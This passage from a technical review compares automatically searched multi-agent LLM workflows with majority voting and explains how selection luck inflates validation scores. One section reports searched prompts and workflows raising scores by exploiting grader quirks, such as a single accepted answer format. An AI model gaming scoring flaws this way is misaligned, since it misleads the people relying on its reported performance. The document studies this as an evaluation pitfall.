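| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis can be split into parts that proceed separately, with one agent reading the news while another searches company filings and a third studies operations. A single agent tended to follow one line of enquiry at a time and cover too little. The centralized team scored 28 points higher than the single agent, and the independent agents, which exchanged no messages, scored about 20 points higher. Most of the gain therefore came from covering more material, and coordination added a smaller amount.

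Crafting tasks have short, strictly ordered solutions. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into the grid and crafts the item. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. Each handover took effort and could lose information about the game state.

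The cost of handovers grows under a fixed budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every design. Spread over a single agent's 7.2 turns, that is about 670 tokens per turn. A centralized team took 27.7 turns, which leaves about 170. (The match probably doesn't cover all the text. The centralized teams succeeded nearly as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies about three times the total use.)

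The burned-area question has both kinds of structure. Splitting the steps for one date between agents would resemble the crafting example. Ordinary code can process the two dates in parallel without a second agent. Separate agents are more useful when each branch requires its own judgement, for example when one agent searches satellite archives while another looks for fire-service reports.

#### The 45% threshold

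Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. They conclude that additional agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. In standardized units, the effect of more agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent accuracy).

This reaches zero at 0.040 ÷ 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to roughly 45%. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each used only 20 tasks.

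The crossing point could be far from 45%, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second coefficient also became much less certain when the researchers allowed for the data coming from only six benchmarks. They still call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term that held up best in that check shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The office tasks don't fit the threshold neatly either, since a single agent solved 63% of them and the decentralized team still gained about three points.

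The evidence for the paper's other warning, that teams do worse when there are many tools, is similarly weak. The tool counts come from only six benchmarks, which also differ in many other ways. The office benchmark has the most tools, but teamwork produced only small gains and losses there. How much the steps depend on one another explains the largest gain and the largest loss better than the number of tools does.

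## Searched workflows against majority voting across domains

AFlow and ReAct tied on ToolBench even though AFlow had no tools, so that result is weak evidence of how well AFlow's search works. Reasoning tasks are a better test, and majority voting is the obvious method to compare against because it needs no design work. Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that voting nearly always wins. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, by Jiawei Xu and colleagues, found that searched workflows beat hand-designed methods on most benchmarks. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, by Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, found that teams of small models could beat a larger model's single attempt on some puzzles.

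### An audit of six automatic systems

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested AFlow, ADAS, MaAS, MAS-Zero, MAS-Orchestra and an older system called DyLAN. In DyLAN, four agents with different job descriptions answer the question, and a model ranks them and keeps the best two for further rounds. The baseline was a majority vote among five chains of thought. The systems ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

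The table shows GPT-5's accuracy and total cost on four benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and HLE-Maths has very hard mathematics problems. SWE-Bench Lite requires writing patches that fix real bugs in Python projects, and BrowseComp-Plus requires searching for hard-to-find facts.

| Task | One chain of thought | Majority voting | AFlow | ADAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.1% ($7) | 87.4% ($46) | 84.1% ($275) | 85.2% ($832) |
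| HLE-Maths | 29.9% ($34) | 33.9% ($116) | 32.7% ($785) | 34.6% ($847) |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 43.9% ($15) | 57.1% ($286) | 39.1% ($998) | 27.2% ($125) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.3% ($13) | 83.9% ($67) | 75.8% ($190) | 67.6% ($650) |

AFlow trailed voting on all four tasks. It also trailed with GPT-4o, scoring 52.0% against 54.6% in science, 2.8% against 4.8% in mathematics, 10.6% against 22.0% in code repair and 59.9% against 67.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. Across all models and tasks, including a finance task described below, AFlow scored lower than voting in 16 of 18 combinations of model and task, and lower than a single chain of thought in 12. With Gemini on SWE-Bench Lite, AFlow cost $434 and its final workflow fixed none of the issues.

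ADAS had its three largest deficits on the tasks where it was given ten or fewer search rounds. To save money with GPT-5, the researchers cut its usual 30 rounds to 15 for mathematics, 10 each for BrowseComp-Plus and the finance task, and 5 for code repair.

The costs include both the search and the final test. In the table, AFlow cost 3 to 7 times as much as voting, and ADAS cost 0.4 to 18 times as much. A developer pays for a search only once, so dividing its cost among fewer than 300 test questions overstates the cost per question in long-term use.

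#### Exceptions to the headline

Some systems did beat voting on HLE-Maths with stronger models. With GPT-5, MAS-Zero scored 38.2% and MAS-Orchestra 37.6%, compared with 33.9% for voting. MAS-Zero cost eleven times as much as voting, but MAS-Orchestra cost only 27% more, not counting the training of its orchestrator. With Gemini, DyLAN scored 32.1% and voting 26.2%. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that a team helps only when the underlying model is good enough. AFlow didn't beat voting with these models, and scored only 19.0% with Gemini.

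DyLAN also beat voting by about four points on GPQA-Diamond, at lower cost, with both Gemini and GPT-OSS. The difference is only seven questions, so it could be luck, but the result doesn't fit the claim that automatic systems cost more and do worse.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined 107 of the audit's results. On average, the automatic systems scored 0.7 points below a single answer and 4.1 points below majority voting. In 75 cases, a simpler baseline with no larger budget did at least as well. In 7 cases, the automatic system was ahead of a baseline with at least the same budget. The other 25 were undecided.

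#### Voting on patches and searches

A program can easily count votes on multiple-choice questions, but two patches that fix the same bug rarely match line for line. Jwalapuram and colleagues report using a five-sample majority vote on every benchmark but don't explain how they counted votes for patches. If all five patches differed, a plain vote would have to pick one arbitrarily and do about as well as a single attempt. But with GPT-5, voting scored 13 points higher than one chain of thought. Either the system had some way to select better patches, or the two baselines differed in other ways.

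The costs also suggest a difference, since five samples should cost about five times as much as one, but the GPT-5 vote on patches cost 19 times as much. This makes code repair the least reliable comparison in the audit, even though it shows some of the largest gaps.

Answers in BrowseComp-Plus are short facts, which are easier to match. But the test may have involved little searching. A single chain of thought with GPT-4o scored 64%, which is implausibly high for a model answering such questions from memory. It cost about 12 cents per question, enough for nearly 50,000 input tokens at GPT-4o's usual price of $2.50 per million. Both figures suggest the prompt already contained the documents. The researchers acknowledge they didn't test live use of outside services.

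Voting had another advantage, because its published scores are the best the researchers observed across the entries for the different systems. If six versions of the baseline differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would average about 2.5 points above a typical one. That would explain most of AFlow's deficit in science and mathematics with GPT-5, but not its deficits of 8 and 18 points on the other two tasks.

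### Searches that rediscovered voting

Jwalapuram and colleagues also read the 14 final workflows that AFlow produced with three models on five tasks. Seven ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven scored lower than the five-sample vote.

The researchers call this design functionally identical to majority voting, but it takes three samples instead of five, and AFlow's usual Ensemble operator doesn't count votes. In the earlier two-answer example, where each sample is right 60% of the time, a vote among three would be right 65% of the time, compared with 68% for a vote among five. Some of the deficit may therefore come from taking fewer samples.

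The audit also limited AFlow to three operators on every task: a call with a custom prompt, a chain of thought, and an ensemble. It left out Programmer and Test, which run code and featured in AFlow's largest gains in the original study. The optimizer could still have used custom prompts to build a planner or a reviewer, but a search that can only call a model and combine answers is likely to end up with some form of voting.

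Voting was also the main pattern that helped in ADAS's designs for GPQA-Diamond. Designs with voting averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the overall mean, while more specialized forms of teamwork made almost no difference.

The other systems had useful-looking parts that did little:

- In DyLAN, the agents agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5. Replacing the expert roles with generic assistants changed accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%.
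- MAS-Zero's judge rarely chose the workflows that the system had designed for the question. They supplied less than 15% of final answers, and GPT-4o chose the plain chain of thought more than 45% of the time.
- MAS-Orchestra never chose its voting agent on any of the five tasks. It chose debate for 85% of its agents on GPQA-Diamond and 79% on the harder HLE-Maths, so it wasn't saving debate for difficult questions.

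### A finance task built for teamwork

Automatic teams might have done badly because the benchmarks contained no work worth dividing. To test this, Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a program that generates finance questions with separate parts. Each question includes a month of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. Each investor has also sold shares in one company before buying them. The task is to find who could have bought those shares first, or last, at a price that met a profit target for the whole portfolio.

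Let s be the selling price, n the number of shares, G the profit on the investor's completed trades, C the cost of those trades and t the target. The highest acceptable buying price is

p = (s + (G − tC)/n) ÷ (1 + t).

In one example, three investors had sold Nvidia shares at $184.84 and needed an overall profit of 1%.

| Investor | Profit so far (G) | 1% of cost so far (tC) | Shares (n) | Highest buying price | First suitable date |
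|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | $957.00 | $526.27 | 64 | $189.67 | 29 December |
| Kevin | −$792.37 | $636.47 | 83 | $165.97 | None |
| Michael | $540.14 | $623.19 | 69 | $181.82 | 20 January |

The answer is George. Each investor's calculations are independent of the others until the last step, so they can run in parallel. But within each investor's calculations, one wrong price can make every later result wrong.

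#### The hand-built pipeline

The researchers wrote their own workflow for the task:

1. A model extracts the investors' names, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner.
2. A Python program starts a separate chain of steps for each investor.
3. An extractor model finds that investor's trades and prices.
4. A calculator model reads only the extracted figures and works out the highest buying price.
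5. The extractor finds the dates on which the price was low enough.
6. The Python program compares the dates and names the winner.

| Design | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.1% ($170) | 26.1% ($15) | 57.0% ($478) |
| AFlow | 19.8% ($293) | 20.3% ($18) | 56.9% ($901) |
| Hand-built pipeline | 22.6% ($245) | 36.1% ($5) | 96.5% ($555) |

With GPT-5, the pipeline solved nearly every problem and cost 16% more than voting. With GPT-OSS, it scored ten points higher than voting and cost about a third as much. It made almost no difference with GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in finding prices and calculating with them.

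A small difference in reliability at each step could produce such a wide spread. With four investors and three model steps for each, there are twelve steps that can go wrong. If every one has to be right, a model that gets each step right 99.7% of the time solves 96% of the problems, while one at 92% solves only 37%. (Some errors don't change the winner, so this is only a rough model.)

Two automatic systems beat voting on this task by a statistically significant margin in three cases. DyLAN gained 6.6 points with GPT-OSS at five times the cost, and 4.3 points with GPT-5 at 2.5 times the cost. MAS-Orchestra gained 6.0 points with GPT-5 at 1.9 times the cost. No automatic system came close to the hand-built pipeline with GPT-5.

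These smaller gains depend heavily on the baseline. Jwalapuram and colleagues' project page lists GPT-5 with voting at 49.1% on the same task, eight points below the score in the paper. Against that lower score, AFlow would lead by nearly eight points instead of tying. The paper uses the best observed score, which may explain the difference. The pipeline's larger lead holds with either baseline.

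The pipeline's success is good evidence that dividing work can help, but it doesn't show that people generally design better workflows than search programs do. The same researchers wrote the questions and the pipeline, so they knew exactly which steps were necessary, whereas AFlow had to discover them from only 16 validation questions. The comparison also lacks a single agent with a Python tool. Such an agent could read the price tables into a program and do all the calculations there, perhaps without help from other agents.

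### Searched workflows that beat hand-designed ones

Jiawei Xu and colleagues repeated AFlow's six original benchmarks and got a much better result for search. GPT-4o mini ran every design, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the optimizer for the searches. They also built OneFlow, a variant of AFlow that takes cost into account. It searches for the workflow with the highest value of

α × performance − β × cost,

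where α and β set how much each one matters. OneFlow uses two optimizer models. The first proposes an improvement after reading detailed records of failed runs, and the second looks for a cheaper way to get the same benefit.

| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Majority voting | AFlow | OneFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.3 | 89.8 | 90.1 | 91.6 |
| MBPP | 73.3 | 71.9 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
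| MATH | 50.9 | 37.7 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| HotpotQA | 71.2 | 67.3 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 78.9 | 79.4 | 83.1 | 81.1 |
| Total cost of running the tests | – | $4.92 | $6.28 | $2.14 |

Both searched designs beat majority voting on every benchmark, and OneFlow's workflows cost less than half as much to run. These costs don't seem to include the search.

The voting baseline is suspiciously weak, however, scoring 13 points lower on MATH than a single chain of thought. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which could remove the benefit of voting but shouldn't make it harmful, so something else probably went wrong, such as how the program extracted or combined answers. Voting with the same model scored 50.4% on MATH in the original AFlow study, and using that figure reduces AFlow's lead over voting from 18 points to 5. The paper's scores for a debate among personas also exactly match its chain-of-thought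 scores on five of the six benchmarks, which could be a copying error.

Chain-of-thought is therefore a better comparison on MATH and MBPP, and AFlow beat it by about five points on each. These are also the benchmarks where running code helped most in the original study.

Searched workflows beat voting in a separate test on shopping questions. The researchers chose ten multiple-choice tasks that were difficult for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as picking a related product or judging a review. Chain-of-thought averaged 62.8% across the tasks, voting 64.2%, AFlow 66.7% and OneFlow 69.9%. OneFlow led voting by nearly six points at about a quarter of the cost. These results are harder to attribute to other causes, because voting showed its normal small gain over a single answer and the questions don't obviously call for running code.

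#### One agent carrying out a team's workflow

Jiawei Xu and colleagues also asked whether searched workflows need several agents. In their alternative, one model carries out the whole workflow in a single conversation. The program sends the planner's instructions in one message and the reviewer's in a later one, and the model answers each in turn. If every agent uses the same model, and each step reads the same text with the same random choices, the result must match that of the multi-agent workflow.

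In the experiments, the single agent processed more text than the separate agents had, because the conversation kept all the earlier steps. Its scores were within about two points of the team's on nearly every benchmark. OneFlow scored slightly higher as a single agent on five of the six benchmarks and the same on HotpotQA. The main exception was AFlow on HotpotQA, which fell from 72.1 to 68.4. AFlow often writes several answers and picks one, and the drop may have occurred because answers written in one conversation aren't independent, since the first is in the model's context when it writes the second.

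A single conversation can also save computation, because a provider can keep the model's internal calculations for text it has already read. The researchers estimated that this would cut the cost of running AFlow's workflows from $6.28 to $4.09. The estimate treats reused text as free, but providers usually charge a reduced price for it. When the researchers measured waiting time with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, AFlow's average fell only from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds, and OneFlow's rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds.

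On TravelPlanner, a tool-use benchmark, the single agent again matched the team's success rate at a lower cost. This supports the idea that a searched workflow is useful for its sequence of steps and prompts, and that assigning each step to a separate agent adds little when all the agents use the same model.

### Small models with searched workflows on puzzles

Search programs normally keep the best workflow and discard the rest. Cadet and colleagues kept every workflow from 1,701 AFlow searches to study which features are associated with high scores. After removing broken workflows and four puzzles that no workflow could solve, they had 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of puzzle. GPT-5.4 designed the workflows, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and nano ran them, with up to 20 model calls per puzzle and no tools. A program checked every answer, so the scores did not depend on a model judge.

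The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 one attempt at each puzzle. The table shows some of the best and worst results for the searched workflows.

| Puzzle | GPT-5.4, one attempt | All workflows, average | Higher reported average | Best workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from written directions | 10% | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Magic squares | 3% | 13% | 36% | 65% |
| Stack permutations | 47% | 51% | 85% | 100% |
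| Sudoku | 58% | 30% | 44% | 100% |
| Logic grids | 52% | 18% | 38% | 100% |
| Twiddle (rotating tiles) | 20% | 1% | 6% | 45% |

The paper reports two workflow averages for each puzzle. The higher one may cover only the best workflow from each search, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Excluding two puzzles that almost no workflow could solve, the searched workflows beat GPT-5.4 on 17 of 24 puzzles by the higher average but on only 7 by the lower one.

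The column of best scores favours search even more. The researchers tested each workflow on 20 puzzles of one difficulty, while GPT-5.4's score covers every difficulty, so the best workflow could be one tested only on easy puzzles. They also used the same 20 puzzles to pick it from hundreds of candidates and to report its score.

Navigation still stands out because even the average score of all the workflows was far above GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 mini scored 15% with one attempt, slightly more than GPT-5.4, which suggests that reasoning wasn't the only difficulty. GPT-5.4 may have misunderstood the expected form of the answer, and a search that uses failed cases to rewrite the prompt could fix this. Giving GPT-5.4 the best prompt from the search would test this explanation.

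#### Features that went with higher scores

Cadet and colleagues looked for patterns in most of the searches and checked them on others they had set aside. In the searches set aside, workflows that began with independent solvers and then combined their answers scored 4.5 points lower than other workflows on the median puzzle. Workflows in which agents took turns adding to a shared document scored 13.5 points higher than those without one, and workflows with longer prompts scored 11.8 points higher than those with shorter ones.

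Differences in setup may explain why the first pattern seems to contradict the audit, in which independent samples were the best feature of ADAS's designs. The puzzle workflows had a model combine the answers instead of counting votes, and their workers ran at temperature 0, which makes answers less varied. A workflow with only independent solvers also used less computation, costing an average of 7 cents per set of 20 puzzles, compared with 20 cents for one that used only a shared document.

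These patterns don't establish causes, because the optimizer selected which features to combine and kept editing the more successful workflows. A longer prompt, for example, may partly be a sign of a later, better-tested design.

### Why the results differ

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. The audit compared search with the best observed version of voting, Jiawei Xu and colleagues compared it with a version that failed on MATH, and Cadet and colleagues compared it with a single attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar effect with one method from Ke and colleagues. The method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

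The searches also had different resources. Jiawei Xu and colleagues used a strong optimizer to design workflows for a weaker executor, as did Cadet and colleagues. The audit used the same model, GPT-4o, to design and run ADAS's workflows. It also used only 32 validation questions for each of its four main benchmarks, while AFlow's original search on MATH used 119 problems. If a workflow is right half the time, its score on 32 questions has a standard deviation of about 9 points from the choice of questions alone, and running the same questions five times doesn't remove that variation.

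Voting also depends on how often a single sample is right, because the correct answer must appear often enough to win. If each sample is right 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least two correct answers out of five is only about 2%. This explains why voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on HLE-Maths only from 4.6% to 4.8%. On puzzles that small models rarely solve at the first attempt, a workflow that checks and corrects a draft can help more than voting.

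When a model already answers most questions correctly, a workflow can improve little. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which covers the same 260 configurations as the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, recommends using the threshold of about 45% single-agent accuracy as a practical selection rule. The audit's results only partly support this rule. The gains on HLE-Maths came from models that scored below 31% alone, but low accuracy does not make improvement likely, since GPT-4o scored 20% on SWE-Bench Lite and every automatic system lowered its score.

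These differences don't explain why AFlow scored lower than a single chain of thought on BrowseComp-Plus with all four models. Its search starts from a single model call and could have returned that call unchanged. The small validation set may have led the search to choose a weaker workflow, the extra steps may have lost details from long documents, or the single call may have had a worse prompt than the chain-of-thought baseline. The audit doesn't give the validation scores that would help distinguish between these explanations.

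OneFlow's lead on the shopping questions is also unexplained, since neither running code nor a broken voting baseline seems to account for it. Its prompts may have given the model useful information specific to those tasks. If so, majority voting with the same prompts should close most of the gap, but nobody has reported that test.

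## Checking that a searched workflow is better and repays its cost

The winning workflow's validation score is usually partly due to luck, as in the earlier example of twenty equally good candidates. Before adopting the workflow, a developer has to find out how much of that score will carry over to new tasks, whether a simpler design would perform as well, and whether the gain justifies the cost of the search.

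### How much luck adds to the best score

AIME, an American mathematics competition, sets 30 hard problems a year with whole-number answers. Suppose a search produces 50 workflows that would all solve 27% of such problems in the long run, and scores each one on 90 independent answers. The standard error of each score is

√(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 90) = 0.047,

or 4.7 points. The highest of 50 independent normal draws lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best workflow should score about 27 + 2.25 × 4.7, or 37.5%. The search seems to have gained ten points, although all the candidates are equally good. With 200 candidates, the best would score about 40%. With 50 candidates and four times as many answers each, it would score about 32%.

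In practice, the 90 answers usually come from 30 problems attempted three times each. Suppose the model never solves 18 of the problems and solves each of the other 12 with probability 0.675, so the average is still 27%. Only those 12 problems can vary from run to run, so the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the expected best score to 34%.

Running a workflow on the same problems five times, as AFlow does, doesn't remove the luck in the choice of problems. In this example, the choice of 30 problems adds a standard deviation of 6 points to any estimate of long-run accuracy. If the workflows have different strengths, the search may also pick one that happens to suit these 30.

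### Searched workflows against random sampling

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, measured this luck on AIME. They compared ADAS with ShinkaEvolve, a program that has language models rewrite and combine earlier programs. Their baseline, random sampling, has a model write many workflows from the same prompt, without access to earlier attempts or scores, and keeps the one with the best validation score. They also ran hand-written workflows that take a majority vote among five or ten samples.

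Gideoni and colleagues followed the protocol of *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which limits a workflow to ten model calls per problem and scores each candidate on three runs of the 2024 problems. They used the 2025 problems as the test set and ran the chosen workflows ten times on the problems from both years.

| Design | 2024, three runs | 2025, three runs | 2024, ten runs | 2025, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
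| Vote among 5 | 28.9% | 23.3% | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| Vote among 10 | 32.2% | 26.7% | 37.0% | 28.7% |
| ADAS | 26.7% | 14.4% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 34.4% | 20.0% | 29.7% | 25.7% |
| Random sampling | 35.6% | 24.4% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Random sampling, two-stage evaluation | – | – | 30.7% | 29.0% |

ShinkaEvolve and random sampling both beat the ten-sample vote on the three-run validation scores, but they fell by 14 and 11 points on the test problems and lost to it there. Luck doesn't explain the whole fall, because the two votes also fell by more than 5 points and no search had selected them. The 2025 problems were probably harder for the model.

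Rerunning the same workflows on the 2024 problems gives a cleaner measure. The best workflow from random sampling fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, close to the figures in the worked example, and ShinkaEvolve's fell from 34.4% to 29.7%. Both votes rose by about 5 points, though neither the workflow nor the problems had changed. A three-run score on 30 problems can evidently be wrong by that much in either direction.

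After ten test runs, ShinkaEvolve had no clear advantage over random sampling. If one run of each method's workflow is picked at random, ShinkaEvolve's scores higher 49% of the time, counting ties as half. ADAS did much worse, but it used GPT-4o to design workflows, while random sampling used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tried ADAS with Gemini and got worse results, often because the workflows crashed. The ten runs re-tested workflows that the searches had already picked as their best, so they don't show how much the results would change if the same method searched again.

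#### Designing without earlier designs

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou reached a similar result for ADAS-style search in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. GPT-4o designed 30 agents per search, and GPT-3.5 ran them. GPT-4o's prompt contained either every earlier design, none of them, or the seven best so far. Even with none, it contained seven hand-written agents, such as chain-of-thought, majority voting and debate. The table gives test scores averaged over three searches.

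| Dataset | Best hand-written agent | All earlier designs | No earlier designs | Best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (calculating from a passage) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

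On every dataset, showing the designer all its earlier designs, as ADAS does, gave a lower score than showing it none. But most of the difference comes from MGSM. On the other three datasets the gap averages 1.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from luck with only three searches. Choosing the best seven designs gave the highest average score on the training examples, but not on the test examples.

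#### Evaluating in two stages

More runs would make selection more reliable, but Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of an AIME score to half a point would take over 60 runs per problem, more than 20 times the usual cost. They therefore give every candidate a short first test and only the promising ones a longer second test. To choose among the finalists, the program estimates how often each would rank first if one score were drawn at random from each finalist's results.

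In the worked example, scoring all 50 workflows on 300 answers each would take 15,000 answers. Scoring each on 90 answers, then the best ten on another 300 each, takes 7,500. If the program chooses by the new answers alone, the highest score among ten equally good finalists should be about 31% instead of 37.5%.

With two-stage evaluation, random sampling found a workflow that scored 29.0% on the test problems, better than the workflow from any single-stage search. This was about the same as the 28.7% scored by the ten-sample vote, which a developer could have written in a few lines without any search.

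A first test can also be too short. *EvoAlloc* (2026) describes a screen that runs each AIME workflow once on 8 of the 30 problems to decide whether to run the full test. A workflow that solves 27% of problems would solve none of the eight about one time in twelve. The final scores also come from the same 30 problems as the search, so they still partly reflect luck in which workflow was selected.

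### When scores can't separate good edits from bad ones

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,030 searches, using seven methods, that kept the model fixed and revised its prompts, its stored instructions or the program around it. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks, two of the methods recorded validation gains that grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. Those gains were based on one run per version. When the researchers ran every intermediate version eight times on the same tasks, they measured changes of between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

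The problem was in the selection step. Given one attempt per task, the program picked the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time. Language models that judged the full record of each attempt did no better, picking correctly 45% to 49% of the time. A search that scores hundreds of answers per candidate should be more accurate, but few developers can afford that many on long tasks.

Some of the 100 candidate sets of instructions were better than others. The best one solved 57.5% of attempts on new tasks, compared with an average of 49.2%, but each had only 160 attempts, so luck could account for much of that lead. A stricter analysis picked the best instructions for each task and subtracted the improvement that 100 equally good candidates would appear to show by chance, which left an improvement of about 3.3 points.

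Some searches produced gains too large to be luck, but often by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In 27 combinations of model and benchmark with gains above 3 points, Zeng and colleagues added a single rule from the revised instructions to the original prompt. This recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule typically catered to a quirk in the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When the researchers repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. AFlow's workflow for HotpotQA similarly gets part of its score by trimming correct answers to a bare phrase.

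### Equal budgets and unseen tasks on Terminal-Bench

A search can also look useful because it gives the model more attempts at the same tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) separates the effect of extra attempts from that of revising the agent's memory on 87 Terminal-Bench tasks. With four attempts instead of one and no other change, the agent solved 23 more tasks. When its memory was also revised between attempts, it solved seven additional tasks but lost five others. If the revision had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 77% of the time.

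*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on all 89 tasks. A harness is the program around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. The search began with a harness that had only a command-line tool, and a model rewrote the harness after each round. Every method except the single attempt had a budget of five attempts per task. The averages cover Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

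| Method | Final answer right, no tests available | Solved at least once, tests available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Shared harness, revised each round | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Separate harness for each task, revised each round | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the first column, the model chose among its independent attempts without knowing which ones had worked. In the second, a program checked every attempt with the benchmark's own tests. The fire agency has no test for whether 400 hectares is correct, so the first column is more relevant to it. The differences in the first column are small for an average of two runs, but they give no reason to pay for a search instead of trying again.

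The fairest measure of the shared harness is its score on a single attempt. When tests guided the search, it scored 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original, but this was on the same tasks used to improve it. For a stricter test, Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, chose a harness on 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and the searched harness both averaged 63.2%. Doubling the number of rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help either. A test on 34 tasks could miss a gain of three or four points, but not a large one.

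Searching and testing on the same tasks is still common. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) follows earlier work in using all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for both, but *DarwinX* includes some tests on separate tasks. Its searched agent solved 68.3% of held-out tasks on another command-line benchmark, more than any off-the-shelf agent it was compared with. The method accepts a revision only if the revised agent solves new tasks and still solves the old ones, which may prevent some harmful edits.

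Wang and colleagues also found a setting where revising the harness clearly helped. On the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own tools, skills and memory during the game. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Claude wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times, enough to justify the effort of writing them within the same game. These agents adapted to one game at a time while receiving detailed feedback. The result supports letting an agent build tools for a long task, but it provides little evidence about whether a workflow found on past questions will suit new ones.

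### A procedure for checking a searched workflow

The following steps would catch most of these problems. They suit a developer who wants to know whether to replace a hand-written workflow.

1. **Set aside the test questions before the search starts.** Split them by the source of the data. Two questions about the same fire share images, so they belong on the same side.
2. **Write a strong simple baseline.** Give it the same model, the same tools and any answer-format rule that the search discovers. Add a version that spends as much per question as the searched workflow, for example by voting.
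3. **Run a random search with the same budget.** Have the optimizer write independent candidates from the same prompt, with the same operators and the same number of scored answers.
4. **Score the finalists again on fresh validation questions.** Choose one and stop editing it.
5. **Run the chosen workflow and the baselines several times on the test set.** Report the difference with a 95% confidence interval.
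6. **Repeat the test after changing the model or some of the tools.**

The prompt in step 3 needs to be the same for each search method because domain knowledge can matter more than the method. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to pack circles into a square. All three runs with expert hints in the prompt found the best packing reported for ShinkaEvolve, but only one run without hints did. If random search matches the more elaborate method, the developer can still use the winning workflow but has no reason to maintain the elaborate search.

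Step 4 matters most when the top workflows have close validation scores. In *Agent-UCT* (2026), one workflow beat another on validation, with an F1 of 73.1 against 72.5, but did worse on the test questions, with 63.2 against 69.1. Going back to the search after a disappointing test result would turn the test set into a second validation set.

#### Reading the confidence interval

Running both workflows on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, since questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Let b be the number that only the searched workflow gets right, c the number that only the baseline gets right, and n the total. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

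√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n.

Suppose that on 100 questions, the searched workflow gets 11 right that the hand-designed one gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 6. The searched workflow leads by 5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −3 to 13, so it could easily be worse. If the counts are 44 and 24 on 400 questions, the lead is the same and the interval runs from 1 to 9. With several runs per question, the developer should first average each workflow's results on each question, then calculate the interval from the per-question differences between the workflows. Treating 30 questions run ten times as 300 separate questions would make the interval too narrow for predicting performance on new questions.

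The developer may care more about the worst plausible result than the average. If the searched workflow costs more, a sensible rule is to adopt it only when the gain at the lower end of the interval is still worth the extra cost.

#### Testing a workflow or a search method

Checking one workflow requires repeated runs of that workflow. To claim that one search method is better than another, a researcher also has to repeat the searches, because each search may find a different workflow. Zeng and colleagues give the number of searches needed per method as

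N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ Δ)² × (τ² + σ²).

Here Δ is the true difference between the methods, σ is the standard deviation between repeated tests of one workflow, and τ is the standard deviation in true quality between workflows from different searches. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

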